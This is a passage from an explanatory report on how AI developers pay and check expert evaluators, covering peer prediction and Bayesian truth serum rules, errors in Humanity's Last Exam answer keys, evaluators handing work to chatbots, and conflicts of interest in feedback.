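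In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, each answer is truly safe or truly unsafe. If she is right with probability $p$, her colleague is right with probability $q$, and a share $\pi$ of the answers is safe, her average reward works out as

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Her reward rises linearly with her accuracy, so there is no pass mark she could aim to just clear. But if her colleague guesses ($q = 0.5$), she earns nothing however careful she is.

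The reward also shrinks when nearly all the answers are safe, as Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge. Suppose careful reading costs a physician $2 more per answer than guessing. At 0.22 points per answer, the developer must pay a little over $9 a point. Over 50 answers, the physician earns about $100 on average, with a standard deviation of roughly $40. Physicians who accept 90% of answers and match on 84% earn 0.84 − 0.82 = 0.02 points per answer. The developer would have to pay them $100 a point, and the standard deviation would rise to about $375 on the same average. Few physicians would accept pay that varied so much by chance, so the developer would first need to add more bad answers to the sample.

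### Collusion and shared shortcuts

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else is careful and honest, each evaluator does best by being careful and honest too. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation where nobody gains by changing course alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof assumes that every item has a yes-or-no answer, that careful evaluators are right at least half the time, and that evaluators can't collude because they don't know whose answers the developer will compare with theirs.

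But experts on the same project may know each other. If they agree in a group chat to reject every conversation with an odd case number, their answers match on every shared conversation but on only half of the unrelated ones. They then earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points per answer, more than twice what honest physicians earn.

Secretly including a trusted expert on the panel would be less effective if evaluators could use case numbers to coordinate their answers. In the model, they have no case numbers, and careful honesty is essentially the only equilibrium if there is even a small chance that a truthful expert also judges each item. With case numbers, a physician would still earn more by keeping to the agreement to coordinate unless the developer compared her with the trusted expert on about 70% of her answers.

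Physicians can also end up with the same shortcut without talking to each other. If 30% of the answers don't advise seeing a doctor, and everyone rejects exactly those, they earn 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 points per answer without judging the medicine. A developer can make shortcuts harder to find by hiding case numbers and choosing items so that obvious features, such as length, don't predict quality. But a rule that only compares reports can't distinguish a shared shortcut from shared knowledge. It also gives too few points to a correct minority. The two lawyers in the earlier example, who trained under a different country's law, would tend to lose points wherever that law gives a different answer.

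### Scoring forecasts

Some judgements can eventually be checked. A physician may think that a patient in a real conversation was probably having a heart attack, and hospital records may later show whether he was. In such cases, the developer can ask her for a probability and pay her by a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which people earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe.

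Not every sensible-looking formula has this property. Suppose the developer pays $100 times the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true. If she believes the chance of a heart attack is 70%, she earns $58 on average by saying 70% and $70 by saying 100%, so she has a reason to exaggerate. The quadratic rule fixes this by paying

$$\$100 \times \left(1 - (x - r)^2\right)$$

where $r$ is the probability she states and $x$ is 1 if the patient had a heart attack and 0 if he didn't. She now earns $79 on average by saying 70% and only $70 by saying 100%. In general, stating $r$ when she believes $b$ costs her $100 × (r − b)² on average. Another proper rule, the logarithmic one, pays in proportion to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. It punishes confident mistakes severely, and someone who gave the truth a probability of zero would owe an infinite amount.

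A physician who dislikes risk may still report a probability closer to 50% than the one she believes. If she says 50%, she gets $75 under the quadratic rule whatever happens, which she may prefer to a gamble worth $79 on average. *Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman et al., 2009) proposes a way to correct stated probabilities for people's attitudes to risk. In its experiment, participants judged the future performance of stocks. The correction reduced the errors in how their probabilities added up, but did not eliminate them.

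Proper scoring rules would suit a developer that uses experts' stated confidence to decide when to pay for a second opinion. But these rules need a recorded outcome to score against, and most chatbot answers don't have one. Miller and colleagues point out that outcomes can also come too late to motivate anyone, or depend on the forecast. If the developer blocks an answer because a physician called it dangerous, nobody will find out whether it would have hurt someone.

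### Predicting a colleague's verdict

Peer prediction takes its name from a method by Miller and colleagues that uses a colleague's report in place of a later outcome. A physician says only whether an answer is safe. The developer uses her report to calculate the probability that a colleague will call the same answer safe, then scores that probability against what the colleague says.

Their worked example concerns product quality, but the same numbers can describe a chatbot whose answers are half good and half bad. Physicians call 85% of the good answers safe and 45% of the bad ones. If a physician finds an answer safe, a colleague will agree 71% of the time. If she finds it unsafe, the colleague will still call it safe 54% of the time, so paying her for agreement would lead her to say "safe" anyway.

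Under the logarithmic rule, her average score for honestly reporting "unsafe" is

$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

and for falsely reporting "safe" it is

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

By lying, she makes the developer forecast 71% when the true chance is 54%, and the scoring rule charges her for the bad forecast.

The developer can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply the scores to increase the reward for honesty. For a lie to cost a physician $1 on average, the developer would have to pay about $15 per point. A physician who honestly reported "safe" would then receive roughly $13 more if her colleague agreed than if he didn't.

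The calculation requires the developer to know how often physicians approve good and bad answers, and the physicians to believe the same figures. Developers rarely have these figures for a new model. The method also has a higher-scoring equilibrium than honesty, in which everyone always says "safe". Each physician then scores ln 0.71, about −0.34, every time, while honest physicians average about −0.63.

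### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a rule that does without those figures, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each physician gives her own verdict and also predicts what share of her colleagues will give each verdict. A verdict $k$ then scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave it and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted (for $n$ people, the $n$th root of the product of their predictions). A verdict scores above zero if it turns out more common than the group predicted.

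Suppose 100 physicians judge a chatbot's advice about an overdose. These numbers are invented.

| | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Share who gave this verdict | 30% | 70% |
| Share predicted by those who said "unsafe" | 40% | 60% |
| Share predicted by those who said "safe" | 15% | 85% |
| Geometric mean of all predictions | 20.1% | 76.6% |
| Score | +0.40 | −0.09 |

Most physicians called the advice safe, but those who called it unsafe get the higher score because their answer was more common than the group had predicted. They would have earned less if pay depended on agreeing with the other physicians.

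Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why honest answers should earn the most. People treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so a toxicologist who sees a danger will expect more colleagues to see it than someone who doesn't. She also knows that the predictions of those who see no danger will pull the group's average below her own estimate. She therefore thinks "unsafe" is likely to be more common than the group predicts. A colleague who sees no danger can reason the same way about "safe". One of them will be wrong, but each does best by giving the answer they believe.

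The full rule also scores the predictions, so that people take them seriously. If a physician predicts that a share $y_k$ will give verdict $k$, she receives an additional

$$\alpha\sum_k \bar{x}_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the weight on predictions.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that real people meet the theorem's assumptions. For example, the theorem implies that everyone with the same opinion makes the same prediction, but they don't. It also assumes a large group. Weaver and Prelec maintain that honesty is best on average even in very small groups, though the scores are less stable. In a panel of five, for example, a second "unsafe" verdict raises that verdict's share from 20% to 40%, which adds 0.69 to its score. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider the need for many reports per item a serious limitation.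 A later version of the truth serum works for small groups, but they note that people can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

The predictions also take time. A physician who has spent an hour on a long case can add a prediction in a few seconds, but the extra question could noticeably slow her down on short answers.

### Players who learned to coordinate

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a peer prediction rule in a game on Mechanical Turk. Players took the role of children on Halloween who had each secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house. Two kinds of house gave out the candies in different proportions, so one child's candy was evidence of what the others had. A clown asked each child which candy they had, and paid them according to their own claim and the other players' claims. A total of 1,988 people played 861 games, mostly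 of 20 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other but saw a summary of earlier claims. Each received $1 plus their average reward per round.

The table shows the average reward per round under each payment rule.

| Players per game | If all are honest | If all always make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | Share of games where all claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46% |
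| 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games by the end |
| 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
| 1 | $0.90 flat | $0.90 flat | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

When coordinated lies paid best, many players coordinated without communicating. In the second version, both candies paid the same but gummy bears were slightly more common, and some players said afterwards that they had deliberately reported gummy bears for that reason. The last two peer prediction rules discouraged this strategy by making it unprofitable for everyone to make the same claim, but only 16% to 20% of the players under those rules told the truth throughout.

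People on flat pay were far more honest, even though honesty earned them nothing extra. Gao and colleagues suggest that telling the truth was the easiest thing to do, while a complicated payment rule prompted people to look for tricks. The comparison is imperfect because those on flat pay played alone and saw nobody else's claims. The instructions in every version also presented false claims as an acceptable part of the game, and few physicians would see a false medical opinion that way.

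The game also required no effort to be honest, since a player knew her candy without doing any work. A physician may have to read ten pages before she can form a judgement, and flat pay gives her no reason to read them. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes much more effort than gaming the rule. Expert evaluation is often such a task, but they didn't test one. A developer that tries peer prediction on experts should at least hide colleagues' verdicts and keep changing whose answers it compares, because players in the game kept the same partners and saw their partners' claims for 20 rounds or more.

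*Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) reports more favourable results. In its online opinion polls, peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. This is encouraging for public polls with many scattered participants, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work for ten cardiologists who know each other.

### Testing the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum in a setting where they could detect false answers. In their first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses read 72 names and terms from fields such as philosophy and the life sciences, and said which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each. In the control group, a random third won $25 each, and the researchers simply asked everyone to be honest. Some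 people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie.

People in the truth serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones, even when they could earn the extra 10 cents. They also took longer (7 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds), so they were probably more careful as well as more honest. The test is relevant to expert panels because chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer who is in a hurry or embarrassed may approve a citation she only thinks she has heard of.

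The researchers didn't show participants the formula but told them that the method rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had published it in *Science*, so the announcement may have accounted for part of the effect. But in a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid people by their scores without explaining anything, and the participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. This suggests that the payments themselves had some effect. In a crowd-work experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, the truth serum was one of the two best of fourteen schemes. This result is harder to interpret because, according to Gao and colleagues, the experiment used a description of the truth serum as part of one scheme and didn't set out to evaluate the rule.

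John, Loewenstein and Prelec used the truth serum on professionals in 2012, though the professionals were not judging anyone else's work. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities an anonymous survey about questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. Respondents said whether they had engaged in each of ten practices. They also estimated how many other psychologists had, and how many of those would admit it. Every respondent earned a donation to charity. The researchers told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were according to the truth serum, and included a link to the article that describes it.

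| Practice | Admitted in control group | Admitted with truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to report all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after finding the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reporting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The truth serum tended to have a larger effect for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. The two middle differences are too large to be easily explained by chance, but the one for falsified data could be due to chance. Nobody could check the answers, so interpreting more admissions as more honesty assumes that few scientists would confess to something they hadn't done.

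An expert who rates a chatbot's answer usually has nothing to confess, so the benefit would probably be smaller for ordinary verdicts. The closest parallel is asking how she works, such as whether she read the whole document or used a chatbot to write her comments. A developer could ask a large panel such questions anonymously and apply the truth serum to the replies to get a better estimate of how common these habits are.

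### Scoring written comments

All these rules score a verdict or a number, although a physician's comments are often more useful to the developer. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) is part of newer research that extends peer prediction to written feedback. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a version for comparing AI models' answers to a question. A separate language model predicts one participant's answer using another's, and the participant whose answer helps most gets the highest score. The reasoning is that someone who understands a problem can often also predict others' mistakes, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict what a better-informed person will say.

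One way to apply this to experts' comments is to score a comment $S$ by how much it raises the probability that the language model gives to a colleague's comment $T$:

$$\log_2\frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(T)}$$

Suppose a chatbot has recommended amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy. For simplicity, the model predicts only whether the colleague will mention the allergy. It puts the probability at 5% before reading the first physician's comment, which points out the allergy, and at 40% afterwards. If the colleague does mention it, she scores log₂(0.40/0.05) = 3. If he doesn't, she scores log₂(0.60/0.95) ≈ −0.66, because her comment lowered the probability of that outcome from 95% to 60%. A comment such as "clear and well organised" would leave the probability at 5% and score zero whether or not he mentions the allergy.

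If colleagues actually notice the allergy 40% of the time, she earns about 0.8 points on average for mentioning it. But if fewer than about 18% notice it, she loses points on average. She earns less for more unusual knowledge, and an insight that nobody else would have earns her nothing or loses her points. She could earn more by explaining why colleagues will probably miss the allergy, since that would help the model predict their comments, but she would then be writing for the scoring model instead of the engineers.

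The language model has to make good predictions too. A general model may fail to predict which drug interactions a cardiologist would comment on, and evaluators may get credit for shared phrases and stock complaints that appear in every review. An evaluator might also write "the other reviewer will mention the missing references" just to improve the prediction. If several evaluators take the shortcut of pasting the same chatbot's critique, their comments will predict each other very well.

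*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* uses AI models as participants, so it can't show how people respond to such pay. No one appears to have paid doctors or lawyers this way. Before anyone does, a developer could take comments it already has, mix in some vague ones and some written by a chatbot, score them all, and check whether the scores rank them as a trusted expert would. If they don't, the scores aren't fit to determine pay.

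### Whether experts would trust the rule

Ordinary people can learn to use a peer prediction rule. In the Halloween experiment, after an 11-page tutorial of mostly pictures, 79% of those who attempted a quiz on the rules eventually passed. But many who understood the rule used it to coordinate. Weaver and Prelec's participants, by contrast, only had to believe that honesty would pay.

A lawyer who earns $60 one week and $140 the next for equally careful work will ask why, and an assurance may not satisfy her. The developer can't show her the calculation without revealing her colleagues' answers. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, treat this kind of variation as a matter of fairness as well as risk. They simulated several peer prediction rules on three million assessments that students on the edX online course platform had made of each other's work, and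 compared how much the scores varied. Professionals may object even to a stable score if their judgement counts as good only when it fits a pattern in other people's. This is an inference, since none of these studies asked professionals how they would feel about being paid this way.

The alternative is to pay everyone a flat fee and remove the reasons to be dishonest. Miller and colleagues list several, including a wish to be nice, fear of retaliation, conflicts of interest and concern about what others will think. For example, a physician may hesitate to criticise a triage chatbot that her hospital has bought. If the developer receives her verdict without her name, she has less to fear. With a flat fee, she also gains nothing by guessing what her colleagues will say.

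The survey of psychologists suggests that anonymous respondents will often admit to questionable practices without a reward for honesty. In the control group, where honesty earned nothing extra, 91.4% of those who finished the survey admitted to at least one such practice, compared with 94.0% in the group with the truth serum. The survey can't show how much anonymity contributed, because every respondent was anonymous.

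Complete anonymity would make it impossible to question an expert about a puzzling verdict, or to notice that one person is careless. A platform can solve most of this by giving each expert a code, passing only the codes and verdicts to the client, and keeping the list of names to itself. On a panel with a single toxicologist, though, her specialty may identify her. Experts also have to believe that the client never sees the list.

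Experts on flat pay may still put in little effort, a problem that repeated items and golden questions address more directly than peer prediction does. A developer can also calculate $A - B$ for each expert without basing pay on it. The developer could then start by reading the comments of experts who score near zero over several hundred shared items. Experts who know their pay doesn't depend on the score have less reason to reject every odd-numbered case.

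## How incentives can distort feedback

Honest feedback is harder to get when a programme rewards experts for a particular result. The best-documented case is a $500,000 prize fund for questions that AI models couldn't answer.

### Prizes for stumping a model

Humanity's Last Exam is a test for language models with 2,500 public questions, on subjects from Biblical Hebrew to graph theory. Its organisers were the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. According to the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), they paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and nearly 1,000 people contributed.

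Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since models sometimes guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these questions before organisers and trained reviewers approved the final set. But Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers can check the wording of a graduate-level question in that time, but they can seldom check the answer.

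### How the filter collects wrong answers

Models can fail a question because it is hard, or because the contributor's own answer, the *key*, is wrong. The filter treats both cases alike. Let $w$ be the share of submissions with a wrong key, $a$ the chance that the models match a correct key and $b$ the chance that they match a wrong one. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is

$$\frac{w(1-b)}{w(1-b) + (1-w)(1-a)}$$

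Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that the models' answers match 80% of the correct keys and 2% of the wrong ones. The models then fail 180 of the 900 questions with correct keys and 98 of the 100 with wrong keys. A question passes if the models fail it, so 98 of the 278 questions that pass, or 35%, have a wrong key.

Better models make the problem worse. If they matched 95% of the correct answer keys, only 45 sound questions would pass, and 69% of the questions that passed would be faulty. Even in the first example, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the faulty questions to reduce their share to 5%.

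### What the auditors found

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, audited the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions using its own literature-search program and independent experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

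One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas. A model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

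In reply, the organisers put expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. The dispute is therefore partly about how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful. The organisers also started HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they can keep revising.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 HLE questions with teams of experts and several AI models. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle 689. The number of corrections overstates the number of wrong answer keys, because some corrections only improved the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points on the text-only questions whose wording or key had changed, and by 10 points on all the text-only questions,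 so by a rough calculation the changed questions make up about a quarter of that set. Most of the other models' scores imply nearly the same share.

One corrected question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept a piece if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because the hardware can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer might defend the original answer, but the question is a poor test of theory or hardware knowledge because readers have to guess which one it is about.

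A faulty question passes the filter however easy it is, so if the filter did collect faulty questions, they should be easier than the rest once corrected. Consistent with this, all seven models with published figures scored higher on the corrected questions than on the full set, by between 1 point (Gemini 3 Pro) and 14 points (Grok 4.1). However, AI models helped to find and repair the faults, which may have biased the new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. The corrections didn't change the ranking of the seven models, so the faults had mostly made all of them look worse than they were.

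### What the prize adds

The filter would have had this effect even if every contributor had been unpaid and tried their best. If a quarter of the 13,000 questions that passed were faulty, that is about 3,300 of 70,000 attempts, or less than 5%. This estimate is crude, because people often revised a question and tried again, and because reviewers later dropped most of the 13,000. Still, ordinary mistakes by careful people could have produced roughly the error rate the auditors found.

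A prize can increase the number of mistakes that go into the filter. When every model disagrees with a contributor's key, she should ask whether she is wrong, but the chance of winning $5,000 gives her a reason to treat the disagreement as success. She can also keep rewording the question until the models fail, which may make it ambiguous instead of hard. If this raised the share of wrong keys among submissions from 5% to 10%, and the other numbers stayed as in the example, the share among questions that pass would rise from 21% to 35%. However, the organisers chose the prizewinners themselves and asked for each contributor's name and a full solution, so a careless contributor risked some embarrassment.

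Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier also recruited physicists for the exam, on terms closer to piecework. Its page *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* advertised up to $318 for each qualifying problem and solution, depending on quality, accuracy and time spent. Contributors reviewed one another's solutions. Someone who earns money from such questions may be reluctant to reject a colleague's, though nobody seems to have measured this. A computer scientist quoted on the page says "I need to make the models generate wrong answers," which he describes as the opposite of his usual work.

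No published experiment separates the effect of the prize from that of the filter. A developer could run one by paying half its question writers for every correct question and the other half only for correct questions that models fail. Independent experts would then check all the answer keys before the developer filtered any questions, because filtering would mix the two effects.

The most direct remedy is to withhold any reward for difficulty until a second expert, who hasn't seen the key, has reached the same answer. Doing this for the roughly 6,000 candidate questions the exam had after its first round of review would have cost $600,000, more than the whole prize fund, assuming an hour per question at $100 an hour. A developer with less money could start with the questions where several models gave the same answer and the key was different. Models that simply can't solve a question are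 less likely to agree, although they may share a misconception, so an expert still has to decide which answer is right.

The organisers also paid people to find errors, in a bug bounty that ended in March 2025. The terms published by Scale AI let the organisers decide which reports were valid and how much to pay, and disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly. The organisers promised a public list of the reported bugs, which would help outsiders judge those decisions. But FutureHouse still reported many doubtful answers in its audit, published four months after the bounty closed, so either the bounty hunters had missed them or the organisers hadn't accepted their reports.

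Paying evaluators for each failure they find can distort their judgments. A physician who gets $50 for every dangerous answer she finds has a reason to call a borderline answer dangerous. Paying her for her time instead, and having someone else confirm her findings, would remove most of that incentive. The developer would also need to record the searches that found nothing in order to estimate how common failures are.

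### Letting a chatbot do the judging

Evaluators can also save time by handing the work to an AI. Suppose a physician earns $120 for evaluating a conversation that takes an hour to judge properly. If she pastes it into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's verdict and critique five minutes later, she earns $1,440 an hour. If she were paid by the hour, she could bill for the full hour and spend most of it on something else. Tight time limits can lead honest people to do the same, because using a chatbot may be the only way to finish a long case without working unpaid.

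Mint reports that a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI, but the article doesn't include a number. Mercor also requires a small percentage of applicants to share their screens during the AI interview.

The available measurements of how often workers use language models come from groups other than domain experts. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up later that year, estimated the rate at about 30% when the instructions didn't mention AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for example by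 disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Peer reviewers are a closer parallel to expert evaluators than crowd workers who write summaries. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In late 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2026. AI researchers have easy access to language models and may use them more than doctors do. No one seems to have published how often doctors or lawyers who are paid to evaluate AI use it to write their evaluations.

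### Catching it

Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and withdrew it six months later. If 30% of evaluators used AI, about 45% of the people such a detector flagged would be innocent. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. This should worry developers that recruit experts worldwide.

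Newer detectors are much better. Jabarian and Imas (*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025) found that the best detector they tested almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in short passages. But detectors work only on text, so they can't show whether a person or a chatbot chose "acceptable" and a score of 4. They also won't catch a physician who reads a chatbot's critique and then writes the same points in her own words. Time-tracking software can miss this too, since she may have the chatbot open on her phone.

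The usual quality checks don't help much to catch evaluators who secretly submit a chatbot's verdicts. A chatbot will often give the same verdict when an item is repeated. It will also pass many golden questions, especially those a developer selected because a reward model gave the answer a high probability. Agreement between evaluators may not change much. Suppose physicians agree with each other 77.5% of the time, as in HealthBench, and with a particular chatbot 70% of the time. If 30% of them submitted that chatbot's verdicts, agreement across the panel would fall only to about 76%.

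A developer can write golden questions for this purpose by choosing items that experts judge correctly and leading chatbots get wrong, though these go out of date as the chatbots improve. The developer could also phone an expert about a randomly chosen verdict and ask what in the patient's notes decided it. A five-minute conversation would expose most people who hadn't read the notes. It would also give an innocent expert the chance to clear herself, which matters because she can lose both the project and the pay she has already earned if she is falsely accused.

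A simpler measure is to pay evaluators for enough time and tell them clearly whether they may use AI. Even a successful ban has a drawback. In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers who were asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. A ban may still be worthwhile for a developer that wants human judgement, because the AI-written summaries were also more alike.

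### Who benefits from the verdict

An expert who reads every page herself may still have a stake in the verdict, because the developer pays her and usually decides whether to invite her back. Suppose she expects to earn $10,000 from the developer over the next year and thinks a harsh report on its new model would lower her chance of being kept on by five percentage points. The report would then cost her $500 in expected income, which could be more than she earned for writing it.

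A panel can become more lenient even if nobody adjusts a verdict. In a hypothetical panel of 100 lawyers, half approve 90% of a model's memos and half approve 70%. After each project, the developer invites back 80% of the lenient lawyers and 50% of the strict ones, perhaps because the strict ones seem difficult to work with. After three projects, about four-fifths of the remaining lawyers are lenient, and the panel's approval rate has risen from 80% to 86% even though the memos have not improved.

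The pressure on experts to be lenient depends on how the developer will use their feedback. Flattering feedback hurts a developer that is training a model, because the faults that experts overlook will show up in the product. Leniency benefits a developer more when it plans to publish the results or when an internal team needs approval for a release.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied who pays evaluators and measured the effect on their judgements of AI. The audits of Humanity's Last Exam are only weak evidence, because everyone involved had something at stake. The organisers had a reputation to protect, FutureHouse was testing answers with its own software, and Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were in the comparison. Zhai and colleagues' corrections don't seem to have favoured Qwen3-Max, since they raised its score by about 8 points, at the lower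 end of the range for the seven models.

Other fields have better evidence, but it applies to AI only by analogy. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, even though both groups used standard scoring instruments, much as an expert evaluator uses a rubric.

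A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (*Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, 2017) found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Even when researchers report accurately what they saw, sponsors can influence results by choosing the comparison treatment or what to publish. An AI developer could similarly influence feedback by choosing which conversations its physicians judge.

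### Wanting to change the model

Some experts care how the model turns out. The Star describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own jobs obsolete. A developer may fear that such experts will deliberately mark down good work, but one evaluator among thousands can do almost nothing to protect her job that way, and she risks losing the income from evaluating. Resentful experts seem more likely to put in little effort. The journalist in Mint's report worries about job losses but reasons that his leaving wouldn't stop AI.

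Experts who want to shape the model's opinions may exaggerate their ratings, especially on a small panel, where each rating has more effect on the average. Suppose five physicians rate how strongly a chatbot should urge patients to seek care, from 1 to 5, and the developer trains the model towards the average. Four of them give 2, 3, 3 and 4. The fifth believes the right answer is 4, but giving a 4 would make the average 3.2, while giving a 5 would make it 3.4, which is closer to what she wants. So she gives a 5, and her colleagues may start exaggerating too.

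She would gain nothing if the median (the middle score) were used, because it is 3 whether she answers 4 or 5. But the median also ignores how strongly a correct minority objects, and the problem is harder to fix when feedback is complex. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Buening et al., 2025) proves that existing training methods are open to this kind of manipulation, and that in the worst case a single strategic evaluator can do great damage. It also proves that a method that removes the incentive to misreport can perform much worse than the best possible method. These mathematical results concern extreme cases and don't show how often evaluators try to manipulate training.

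### Reducing the influence of the payer

Blinding helps stop a lawyer from favouring her client's model in a comparison, but it does not reduce general leniency when all the memos come from the client.

Keeping the client's name from experts also makes it harder for them to disclose conflicts of interest. A physician who doesn't know the client can't report that she owns its shares or that her hospital uses its chatbot. The platform can instead collect a list of her interests and check it for the client. Disclosing conflicts to a report's readers is a weaker remedy than it looks. In a laboratory game by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005), advisers earned more if other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

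The evidence for **third-party payment** is stronger, though it also comes from another field. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. The researchers rechecked some readings and later added a bonus for accuracy. The randomly assigned auditors were roughly 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the change in payment alone may have had a smaller effect.

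The client funds an expert platform's project and can end it, so the platform is not an independent third party. A fund that several developers pay into would come closer if it assigned experts at random and decided whom to keep by the quality of the reasons they give for their judgments. For a single developer, an inexpensive first step is to ensure that the team whose model is being judged doesn't decide which experts to invite back.

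**Freedom to publish** addresses selective publication, which the other measures do not. Suppose four panels rate the same model, and their average scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of three points. A developer that publishes only the best result will overstate the model's score by about three points on average, even if every panel is honest. An agreement to publish all the results, signed before the work starts, would prevent this. The agreement can allow a delay in publication so that the developer has time to fix a dangerous fault.

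Outsiders also need to see a benchmark's questions and answers to check them. FutureHouse and Alibaba could check Humanity's Last Exam without a contract or anyone's permission because the organisers had released the questions and answer keys. But developers can train their models on public questions, so the organisers also kept a private set, whose answers outsiders can't audit.

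## Keeping experts involved over months and years

A developer will usually want to keep careful, honest experts, because every newcomer has to go through screening, learn the guidelines and do practice items, which takes up other people's time as well. Keeping the same experts also makes it easier to compare versions of a model. If one group of lawyers scores a model's memos in January and another group scores its successor's memos in July, the scores may differ only because the second group is stricter.

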